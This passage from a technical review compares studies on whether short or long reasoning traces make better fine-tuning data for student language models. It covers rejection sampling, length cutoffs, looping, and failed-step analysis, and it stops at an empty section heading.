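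Moonshot used shortest rejection sampling to turn a model that reasons at length into one that answers briefly, and compared it with three alternatives. The first was averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-answering model. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Moonshot used the shortest correct response as the better one and included correct responses more than 1.5 times as long among the worse ones. The third was reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which Moonshot describes as the most token-efficient. It produced a model that scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, compared with 77.5% for the long-reasoning model. Moonshot applied shortest rejection sampling only to the model with averaged weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect.

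*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) does measure it alone. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of about 13,000 maths problems, kept the shortest correct one, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which could already reason. They also tried two other ways to save tokens: deleting the summary that the model writes between its reasoning and its final answer, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for tokens written after the first correct answer. The table gives averages over seven tests of maths, science, coding, common sense and long documents.

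| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8,295 |
| Shortest correct response | 69.7% | 7,536 |
| Closing summary removed | 70.1% | 7,475 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.8% | 6,303 |
| Shortest correct, then reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 6,344 |

Training on the shortest correct responses cut token use by 9% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The largest drop was on AIME 2025, from 68.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy on each of the other six tests changed by 0.6 points or less. Token use also fell outside mathematics, by 17% on common-sense questions but only 5% on coding.

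These gains are modest given that the method samples eight responses per problem. Deleting the summary saved slightly more. Reinforcement learning saved far more, and adding the shortest-correct stage before it made almost no difference to length or accuracy. The researchers still consider that stage useful because it improves a combined score. This score counts a correct answer only if it fits within a token budget, and averages the result over many budgets. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct responses raised it from 71.6 to 74.0. Because the score rewards brevity, an increase need not mean better reasoning.

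The experiment has no student trained on randomly chosen correct responses for comparison. Some of the saving might come from fine-tuning on correct answers of any length, since wrong responses tend to be longer.

### A length limit for the whole dataset

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, included a comparison of this kind. Their method trains a model on its own output for software tasks, in three steps:

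1. Sample three responses to each training question.
2. Discard those with a wrong answer or with an empty or looping trace, and keep the shortest of the rest.
3. Discard any remaining trace that is longer than a cutoff calculated from the whole dataset.

The cutoff is

$$\text{cutoff} = \text{median length} + \alpha \times \text{MAD}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between a trace's length and the median length. The default is $\alpha = 1$.

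For seven traces of 400, 600, 700, 900, 1,200, 1,400 and 9,000 tokens, the median length is 900. The distances from it are 500, 300, 200, 0, 300, 500 and 8,100, and their median is 300. With $\alpha = 1$ the cutoff is 1,200, so the rule discards the two longest traces. With $\alpha = 2$ the cutoff is 1,500, and the rule discards only the longest. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 1,050, and the rule discards the three longest. A few enormous traces can't move this cutoff, as they would one based on the mean. If the longest trace had 16,000 tokens instead of 9,000, the mean would rise from about 2,030 to 3,030, but the cutoff would stay the same.

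The default is stricter than it may look. By definition, about half of all traces lie within one MAD of the median, so the rule discards about a quarter of the data if lengths are spread symmetrically. It usually discards more when the lengths have a long upper tail.

Huang and colleagues tested each part of the method on DeepSeek's 7B distilled version of R1, using MathQA-Python, a set of maths problems that the model solves by writing code.

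| Training data | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.7% | 1,456 |
| One response per question, no cutoff | 73.5% | 1,191 |
| Shortest of three, no cutoff | 74.5% | 1,177 |
| One response, $\alpha = 2$ | 74.4% | 1,071 |
| One response, $\alpha = 1$ | 73.5% | 878 |
| One response, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 72.8% | 836 |
| Shortest of three, $\alpha = 1$ | 74.9% | 877 |

Most of the accuracy gain, about ten points out of eleven, came from fine-tuning the model on its own responses with no preference for short ones. Picking the shortest of three responses added about a point and barely changed the length. Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for plain fine-tuning and shortest-of-three are swapped, so even that gain is uncertain. The cutoff had the clearest effect. At $\alpha = 1$ it shortened output by a further 26% without changing accuracy, while the stricter $\alpha = 0.5$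 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

The full SEER method also matched or beat plain fine-tuning on three other models, with shorter output each time. For Qwen3.5-9B, plain fine-tuning lengthened responses from 1,149 to 1,313 tokens, while SEER shortened them to 664 and scored one point higher. This is better evidence for short training data than the S1-short result because the result held across several models and the token savings were much larger.

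It is evidence for a different rule, though, because the cutoff compares traces across questions and so tends to remove the hard questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may exclude hard questions that need long reasoning, but reply that it filters traces rather than questions. However, only one trace per question reaches the cutoff, so discarding the trace also discards the question. This caused no visible harm on APPS, a harder coding test, where SEER scored 37.5% and plain fine-tuning scored 36.6%.

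SEER and *Correct, Concise and Complete* both started from models that could already reason. Training data with little backtracking poses less risk to these models, because they have already learned to backtrack. Huang and colleagues say they are not trying to create reasoning ability from scratch. The S1-short experiment comes closer to that, since its students were ordinary instruction-tuned models.

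Part of SEER's benefit probably comes from preventing loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it hits the length limit. Huang and colleagues count a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appear at least 20 times. In a survey of open reasoning models on coding problems, they found loops in 86% of the responses that hit the 16,384-token limit. After SEER training, looping responses fell from 85 to 23 out of 1,883 on MathQA-Python, and from 2,755 to 1,711 out of 5,000 on APPS. They compared these counts only with the original model's, so plain fine-tuning may account for some of the drop.

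### Repetition in small students

Small students trained on long traces are especially prone to loops. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared s1 models of several sizes on MATH-500. Some had trained on the original Gemini traces and others on much longer DeepSeek-R1 traces for the same 1,000 questions. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify wrong answers that were long and repetitive. These were more common in smaller students and in those trained on the R1 traces. They made up more than 60% of the wrong answers from the 1.5B student trained on R1 traces. One response repeated the word "wait" 577 times and one paragraph 180 times without reaching an answer.

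Zhang and colleagues blame the training objective. A trace contains thousands of ordinary tokens and a single stop marker, and supervised fine-tuning gives the marker no more weight than any other token. When they examined looping responses from a distilled R1 model, the stop marker was among the five most likely next tokens at the end of 87.5% of the repeated blocks, but the model generated a different token. The Gemini and R1 teachers also differ in style and quality, so comparing their traces does not isolate the effect of length.

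In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems under greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. Its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute the difference to errors in learning.

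Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and rechecks earlier work the other 30%. A weak student can easily imitate the rechecking, but finding the correct step requires understanding the problem, and the student may be unable to tell that step from four other plausible ones. It then does best by spreading the 70% evenly over all five steps, which gives each 14% and leaves rechecking at 30%. In general, if the teacher rechecks with probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish $n$ possible steps, each step gets $(1-p)/n$. With rechecking at 30% and each step at 14%, a student using greedy decoding always rechecks, returns to the same point, and rechecks again. Repeating text also makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

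On this account, long traces are risky for a weak student because they contain many easy steps that make no progress. Short traces contain fewer of these steps, but they don't make the correct step easier to learn. Choosing tokens more randomly has a similar limitation. Pipis and colleagues found that it eliminated most loops, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's.

Small students can also lose accuracy without getting stuck. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 220,000 correct R1 traces. With 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy on three maths tests, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. The share of the Qwen models' responses that included reflection, such as rechecking a step, rose from under 5% to about 75%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the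 students picked up the habit of reflecting before the skill, and that errors had more chances to accumulate in the longer responses. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 while its accuracy fell by 30%.

More data reversed the damage in most models. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above after 32,000. Responses also became shorter as the training set grew. The smallest models had not fully recovered even after 220,000 traces, when accuracy was down from 14% to 11% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 24% to 15% for Gemma-3-1B. These results show that long traces can harm a small student, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether training on short traces would have helped.

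*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 7,500 MATH problems. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces, and the conventional model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. The table gives average scores on five maths tests.

| Student | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5% | 14.8% |
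| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1% | 32.5% |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better on short traces, and all five larger ones, from 7 billion up, did better on long traces. The result for small students has become a standard reference, and *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still summarizes the literature by saying that small students learn better from short solutions. But the change of teacher again confounds length with style, and Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, the setting in which distilled students loop most. Loops that a little randomness would have prevented may therefore explain some of the deficit on long traces. They can't explain all of it, because Luo and colleagues sampled with randomness and still saw small students get worse.

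Even the small student models benefited from some long traces. When Li and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9%, higher than when trained on either kind alone, and Llama-3.2-3B rose to 35.1%.

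## The case for training on long traces

In Li and colleagues' comparison, every student model with 7 billion parameters or more did better when trained on long traces than on short ones. Most of the evidence for training on long traces comes from students with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Supporters argue that long traces contain examples of checking, backtracking and planning, which a student can't learn from a polished solution.

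### What a polished solution leaves out

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, define a long chain of thought by its token count and by what the model does in it, which includes trying several approaches, going back when one fails, and correcting its own mistakes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT2REASON*, add planning and give a calculus example. The model restates the problem, breaks it into steps and finds the derivative, then checks the derivative again because the function appears to decrease everywhere. The derivative was already right, and a textbook solution would have left out the second check.

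A student model trained only on direct routes to the answer has no examples of what to do after a mistake, and it will make mistakes that its teacher did not. Yu and colleagues cite work in which models learned to backtrack when trained with reinforcement learning but not when trained on the shortest correct paths.

This argument is stronger against training on textbook solutions than against training on a reasoning model's short traces. In Hassid and colleagues' sampling tests, even QwQ-32B's correct maths traces contained many backtracking markers such as "wait", so a set like S1-short probably still contains a lot of backtracking.

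In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could write traces that teach these habits. Former maths competitors solved 50 competition problems and recorded their thinking in detail. Over four versions, they added headings such as "But wait...", worked through simple cases first, and put the steps in the order someone might discover them in. The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT contests.

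| Training traces | Number of traces | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, four versions | 50 each | 2,679 to 3,171 | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| Solutions from a conventional model | 2,499 and 4,953 | 1,162 and 1,214 | 12.3% and 11.5% |
| The larger of those sets, with checks or wrong attempts added | 4,953 | 1,345 to 1,406 | 11.1% to 12.4% |
| Traces from QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |

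The human solutions were almost as long as the reasoning model's traces, but the student learned far less from them, so length alone can't explain the difference. Du and colleagues suspect that the human set was harder to learn from because several people wrote it in different styles. Adding self-checks to a conventional model's solutions did not help. Deleting the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces lowered the student's score by only 0.6 points. The researchers conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its vocabulary.

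### Longest, middle and shortest

Yang and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic test of selecting training data by trace length. They started with about 196,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, all with correct answers to maths problems, and took the longest, middle and shortest 2%, 5% and 10%. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on each subset and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest.

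The longest traces gave the best results at all three sizes, and the middle ones beat the shortest. Training on the shortest traces barely improved the student on AIME 2024 and made it worse than the untrained model on the other two contests. The researchers also compared the longest 10% with other ways of choosing about 19,600 examples:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
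|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.0% | 10.6% | 55.8% | 39.4% |
| Random 10% | 33.1% | 26.7% | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| Hardest 10% | 41.0% | 31.2% | 78.7% | 53.0% |
| Longest 10% | 42.5% | 31.2% | 80.5% | 53.5% |
| 10% chosen by length and difficulty | 43.3% | 33.5% | 80.8% | 54.8% |
| Whole pool | 46.5% | 35.2% | 81.6% | 56.0% |

Models trained on the longest 10% of traces beat models trained on a random 10% on all four tests, including by 9.4 points on AIME 2024. But choosing the hardest questions, as judged by another language model, worked almost as well. The best combination gave length three-quarters of the weight and difficulty one-quarter.

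These comparisons are between different questions, and the paper's examples show how much the questions differed. One short trace adds 6 and 4 and then adds 30. Another contains no reasoning. The shortest subset may therefore have failed more because of trivial questions and empty traces than because of concise reasoning. The subsets also had the same number of examples, so the longest gave the student more tokens to learn from.

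In a second pool, of 110,000 Chinese questions on many subjects, training on the 10% with the longest traces beat training on a random 10% by 3.3 points on AIME 2025, 3.6 on AMC 2023 and 2.8 on OlympiadBench. The first two gains were smaller than in the maths pool, and the third was about the same. Selecting for length here partly meant selecting maths over other subjects. For example, the trace for a hard problem about sequences had a length of 6,427, compared with 501 for a question about the colour of mung bean porridge.

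Training on long traces did not always make the student write more. Yang and colleagues found that students trained on their combined selection gave shorter answers to AIME 2025 problems, with fewer words like "wait", than students trained on subsets chosen in other ways. They think poorer data taught students to keep rethinking without making progress. In contrast, *Z1* (2025), a study of training on code, reports that a student trained on a subset of long traces, averaging 2,216 tokens, reasoned for longer than one trained on a subset of short traces, averaging 807.

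### The longest examples in s1

The s1 project had already tried choosing the longest traces, with worse results. From the same 59,000 Gemini traces that supplied its final training set, the team built three alternative sets of 1,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that includes the s1 work, gives the scores:

| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
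|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| Evenly across subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| Longest traces | 33.3% | 90.4% | 59.6% |

The s1 results are the main argument against selecting by length alone. The model trained on the final s1 set, which was chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity together, solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems, five more problems than the model trained on the longest traces. The longest-trace model also did slightly worse than one trained on a random set on both maths tests.

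The result is weaker evidence against long traces than it first appears, because the evidence of a loss is confined to maths. On GPQA-Diamond, the longest set beat the random one by 7.6 points. The thesis also gives ranges for the difference between the longest set and the final s1 set, which are −36.7 to 0 points on AIME 2024 and −5.1 to +10.1 on GPQA-Diamond. The final s1 selection also favoured long traces, as a sign of difficulty, so the comparison shows that length should be combined with other criteria but not how much it contributed to the final set.

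The longest traces helped in Yang and colleagues' pool, which excluded wrong answers, but not in s1's, which included them. Wrong answers might explain the difference, since a model's longest attempts are often wrong. But Du and colleagues found that 50 wrong solutions taught their student about as well as 50 correct ones (21.2% and 19.3%, respectively), so wrong answers may not be the cause.

### Filtering a noisy corpus

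Selecting for length produced a much larger gain in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Nvidia. The researchers started with a large, varied corpus of questions and answers whose reasoning averaged only about 550 tokens and was often poor. They kept only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the corpus, and used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model.

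| Fine-tuning data | Maths | Science | Code | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed corpus | 28.4% | 35.2% | 10.2% | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Twice as much of the mixed corpus | 23.5% | 39.7% | 11.8% | 57.1% | 33.0% |
| Answers over 4,096 tokens | 61.0% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 39.9% | 42.7% |

The length filter more than doubled the scores in maths and code, whereas doubling the amount of mixed data lowered the maths score. In maths, the filtered data did as well as 1.2 million curated examples from the OpenThoughts project, whose traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The same starting model scored 60.8% when trained on those examples. A length filter is clearly useful for a developer with a large, uneven corpus and no other measure of quality.

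Filtering for long answers also lowered the score for following instructions by almost 18 points, and the curated set did better on everything except maths. The filter raised the share of maths from 56% in the original corpus to about 75%, which may explain part of the maths gain.

Akter and colleagues call long reasoning a critical marker of quality, which is a narrower claim than saying that length itself helps the model learn. Their filter compares traces of a few hundred tokens with traces of several thousand, so it can separate bare answers from worked ones but doesn't show whether a 12,000-token trace is better than a 6,000-token one. The model had also already seen the mixed corpus during its initial training, so it may have had less left to learn from the short examples.

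### Four lengths for the same 50 problems

The most direct test is another experiment by Du and colleagues. QwQ-32B-Preview had answered each of their 50 problems 512 times, so they could choose correct solutions of different lengths to the same problem. They built four training sets, each with one correct solution per problem, with target solution lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. This held the questions, the teacher and the correctness of the answers fixed.

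The student was again Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of the 256 test problems. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer and the accuracy of a majority vote among all 64.

| Average length of training traces | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2,421 tokens | 19.7% | 27.0% |
| 4,008 tokens | 21.8% | 34.0% |
| 6,049 tokens | 23.3% | 34.8% |
| 7,898 tokens | 22.3% | 37.1% |

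Single-answer accuracy rose by 3.6 points between the first set and the third, then fell by a point. Du and colleagues describe the improvement as slight, and their other experiments suggest it could easily be noise. They trained the same student on eight more sets of 50 solutions, which differed in such things as difficulty and the number of different problems but all averaged between 3,300 and 3,800 tokens. Single-answer accuracy ranged from 18.7% to 21.2% across those sets. With one that averaged about 3,400 tokens, the student scored 19.3%, slightly below its score with the shortest set in the table.

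The difference is clearer under majority voting, where the student scored 27.0% when trained on the shortest set and between 31.6% and 35.9% when trained on the other eight. Solutions of about 2,400 tokens therefore look too short for this student, but the gains beyond 4,000 tokens are too small to be certain. The larger effect on voting resembles Nohara and colleagues' finding that longer outputs can make a model's most common answer more accurate even when its individual answers do not improve.

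With only fifty examples, one unusual solution could affect the result. Training ran for 50 steps on every set, so the longest set also supplied more than three times as many tokens as the shortest. Even the longest set's traces were short by later standards. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B's correct traces averaged 14,800 tokens on contest problems of medium difficulty. The experiment suggests that traces can be too short to teach well, but it did not test traces as long as QwQ-32B's usually were.

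### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so the best training traces may be those that let the model improve most in that later stage. Yeo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They generated long traces with QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model. They sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to make training sets of different sizes, and kept only the attempts with correct answers.

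On MATH-500, the student trained on long traces passed 70% and was still improving at 3.5 billion training tokens. The student trained on short traces levelled off below 55%, gaining only about 3 points when its data increased from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised the long-trace students' scores by more than 3 points and left the short-trace students' scores almost unchanged.

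A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so it cannot reward checking in a student model that never checks its work.

The comparison does not isolate length, because the two teachers reason in different ways. The short traces were conventional solutions, so the result doesn't show whether a developer should choose a reasoning model's shorter or longer attempts. The reward also penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, which encouraged the model to keep working when it was unlikely to be right.

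A second experiment shows that the source of a long trace matters. Yeo and colleagues assembled long traces by prompting a conventional model to clarify, break down and solve each problem, and used OpenAI's o1-mini to write the reflections. They compared these with QwQ's traces, using about 200,000 examples of each.

| Training traces | MATH-500 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled, before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 21.0% | 18.1% |
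| Assembled, after | 52.4% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| From QwQ, before | 54.1% | 21.8% | 32.0% |
| From QwQ, after | 59.4% | 25.2% | 34.6% |

Both students improved on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training data. Only the student trained on QwQ's traces also improved clearly on the other two tests, which cover university-level theorems and a wide range of academic subjects. Like the edited solutions in Du and colleagues' study, a conventional model's work with reflection added was a poor substitute for a reasoning model's own traces.

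Starting from long traces also carries a risk. When Yeo and colleagues rewarded correctness alone, the students' outputs kept growing until they reached the 16,000-token limit. Many attempts then ended without an answer, and accuracy collapsed. They used the length-dependent reward to address this.

### The survey's verdict

In their October 2026 survey of supervised fine-tuning for reasoning, Yu and colleagues describe a preference for longer traces as common in the literature. They say that longer traces improve performance and generalization to unfamiliar tasks, citing Yeo and colleagues. They contrast this with Wu, Wang and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises and then falls with length.

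The survey also cites *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (2025), which tries to separate the effects of length and difficulty. One experiment compared training on examples that each joined two unrelated problems, which doubled the length of the reasoning, with training on examples that each contained one difficult problem. A 32B student scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 after either kind of training, and a 7B student did better with the joined problems.

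The equal scores support a weaker conclusion, that two ordinary problems can be as useful as one hard problem. Joining them also gives the student a second solution to learn from, so it adds content as well as length. It adds no backtracking to either solution, so if length still helps, the benefit can't come only from the checking and recovery that supporters of long traces emphasize.

Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about length are correlational. Longer traces can also differ in structure, problem difficulty, the teacher that wrote them and the number of tokens they give the student. They call for experiments that change one of these at a time. The 50-problem experiment comes closest because it kept the problems and teacher the same, but its longer traces still gave the student more tokens and may have had a different structure.

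## The view that length stands in for something else

The arguments for short traces and for long ones both treat length itself as what matters. A third position is that length only tracks other things a model does while it reasons. A model may write a long trace because it is struggling with the question, because it keeps abandoning attempts, or because it is checking its work. Struggling and abandoning attempts should go with wrong answers, while checking may prevent wrong answers. On this view, length is a rough substitute for what a developer wants to select for, and two traces of the same length can differ greatly in quality.

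### Counting abandoned steps

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues compared length with two other properties of a trace. They tested ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 problems from US maths competitions and the GPQA-Diamond science questions. They measured length in characters because models divide text into tokens differently.

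The first of the other properties was the review ratio, which is the share of a trace that rereads, checks, restates or undoes earlier work instead of moving forward. The second was the failed-step fraction. To measure it, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram with one node per reasoning step, and mark the steps that belonged to failed attempts. Then

$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

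Suppose a model has to find the remainder when dividing $7^{100}$ by 5, and its trace has eight steps:

1. It states the problem.
2. It decides to calculate $7^{100}$ in full.
3. It finds that $7^2 = 49$ and $7^4 = 2{,}401$.
4. It sees that the numbers are growing too fast and gives up on this approach.
5. It notes that 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so it can use powers of 2 instead.
6. It finds that their remainders repeat in a cycle of four: 2, 4, 3, 1.
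7. It notes that 100 is a multiple of 4.
8. It answers 1.

Steps 2 to 4 belong to the abandoned attempt, so the failed-step fraction is 3/8. If the model had taken two more steps to check the cycle, the trace would be longer but the fraction would fall to 3/10. If it had used ten times as many words in step 3, the trace would also be longer but the fraction would stay the same.

An attempt counts as "failed" here only if the model abandoned it, so a trace that goes wrong at the start and never changes course has a failed-step fraction of zero. The measure also depends on Claude's judgment of where each attempt begins and ends. Feng and colleagues found about 90% agreement between their review labels and human ones, but they report no similar check of the failed-step labels.

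To hold difficulty fixed, the researchers subtracted each question's average length and average correctness from the values for each trace. Suppose a model gets 4 of its 16 attempts at a question right, and the attempts average 20,000 characters. A correct attempt of 14,000 characters then counts as −6,000 for length and +0.75 for correctness, and a wrong one of 24,000 characters counts as +4,000 and −0.25. They pooled these differences across questions and calculated the correlation between length and correctness, leaving out questions the model always or never got right.

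Shorter traces were more accurate for most models on both sets of questions, as in Hassid and colleagues' sampling tests. A lower review ratio also went with higher accuracy for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in maths. Only the failed-step fraction correlated significantly with accuracy for all ten models on both sets, and the correlation was always negative. Feng and colleagues plot the correlations on a colour scale without printing the values, so readers can see that the failed-step fraction is the most consistent predictor but can judge only roughly how much stronger it is.

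Another of their measures is also evidence that length isn't the underlying cause. In maths, nearly all the models were more accurate when the shortest path through the diagram from problem to answer had more steps. Solutions that built on more intermediate results were therefore more likely to be right, even though accuracy tended to fall as traces got longer.

### Choosing traces and editing them

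A correlation doesn't show that abandoned attempts cause wrong answers. Feng and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether they do.

In the first, they sampled 64 traces for each AIME 2025 problem and each GPQA-Diamond question, and picked one by failed-step fraction, length or review ratio. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised AIME accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick, and it improved every model's score on both tests. Picking the shortest trace gave most models a smaller gain and did not help gpt-oss-120B on AIME.

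This is better evidence that dead ends predict wrong answers than that they cause them, although the researchers describe it as causal evidence, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change them. If a good early idea both helps the model avoid dead ends and leads it to the right answer, then choosing traces with few dead ends will raise accuracy even if dead ends do no harm. The method also takes a lot of compute, since another model has to read and diagram all 64 traces, whereas measuring their length takes almost none.

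In a repeat on 180 of the harder competition problems, picking the shortest trace reduced Qwen's accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on these problems, but memorized answers ought to make short traces more accurate. Empty or broken responses seem at least as likely an explanation. A rule that always takes the shortest of 64 traces can fail because of a single bad one.

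The second experiment changed the traces. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, and cut each one off just after a failed branch (an abandoned attempt). They had the model generate eight continuations from that point, then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

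| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This is evidence of causation because the experimenters changed the text but kept the question and model the same. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence a model after the model has abandoned it. The summaries preserved most of the gain in three of the four comparisons, which supports this conclusion. In those cases, including the information that an approach had failed did little harm, so the damage seems to come from keeping the full attempt in the text.

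It is less clear that failed branches in particular cause the harm. All 240 traces had ended in wrong answers, so almost any passage in them might have been misleading, and deleting one returns the model to an earlier point with less of that text. The experiment had no control in which the researchers deleted an equally long passage of ordinary steps, and the results give some reason to want one. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with its last failed branch deleted (23.8%) than with everything from the first failed branch onwards deleted (29.4%), even though it had more of its own reasoning to build on. This may be because earlier failed branches were still in the text, but the ordinary steps may also have misled it.

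The researchers also didn't edit any correct traces, where a failed attempt might have helped by ruling something out. Even after the deletions, most continuations were wrong. So abandoned attempts are probably one cause of errors, and partly a symptom of whatever made the model struggle. The experiments trained no models, so they don't show whether a student model learns more from traces with fewer abandoned attempts.

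### Same plan, different length

If abandoned attempts and changes of plan account for the link between length and errors, the link should disappear between traces that follow the same plan. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this with 25 models. They sampled each model many times on the same question and looked for pairs of traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. Software hid the numbers, and a second language model then judged whether the plans matched. Both traces in a pair were the model's own, so nobody had to rewrite or pad a trace to change its length.

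The table shows the accuracy of the longer traces minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. As a check, Wang and Reid had Claude Opus 4.8 rejudge the pairs that could affect the result.

| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
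| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For the independently trained models, such as Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss, the difference was about −0.5 percentage points. For comparison, before Wang and Reid matched the plans, the correlation between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B was −0.252. The distilled R1 models gained 1.9 points from the longer traces. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute it to a quirk of DeepSeek's released models. The result for models not trained to reason is less certain, because it was positive with one judge and negative with another. On the easier GSM8K problems, some of these models clearly did better with the longer trace, and Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

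Wang and Reid had another model label what the extra text in the longer traces contained, without telling it which trace was correct. They then compared the pairs in which only the longer trace was right with those in which only the shorter one was. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in one group than in the other. In the distilled R1 models, however, when the longer trace was right, the extra text was more likely to include checking, or testing an answer by substituting it back into the problem. Checking was also linked to correct longer traces in the independently trained models, although length made almost no difference to those models' overall accuracy.

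This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that traces with more review are usually less accurate. But they count restatement and backing out of dead ends as review, along with checks, and their comparison includes traces that changed plans. A high review ratio can therefore be a sign that the reasoning ran into problems, even if a specific check is useful.

Wang and Reid also gave six models a concise worked solution to each GSM8K problem, about 19 words long, and asked only for the final answer. Padding the solution to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a genuine solution of about 139 words than with the padded one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra tokens help simply by giving a model more computation, although the models were reading a solution rather than producing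 their own.

A serious objection to the paired comparison is that matching the plans removes part of what makes long traces long. A trace that tries two failed approaches before finding a third is unlikely to match one that starts with the third, so the pairs leave out many of the traces in which length is most informative. A result near zero shows that wordiness within a plan matters little, but a much longer sample can still be a warning sign.

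Whether the raw correlation is "spurious", as Wang and Reid call it, depends on why the plans differ. If a model settles on a good or bad plan at the start, and that plan determines both the length and the answer, then matching plans rightly removes a misleading correlation. But extra reasoning can also lead a model to replace a sound plan with an unsound one, or the reverse. The change of plan is then an effect of longer reasoning, and the paired comparison excludes it.

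### Differences between models

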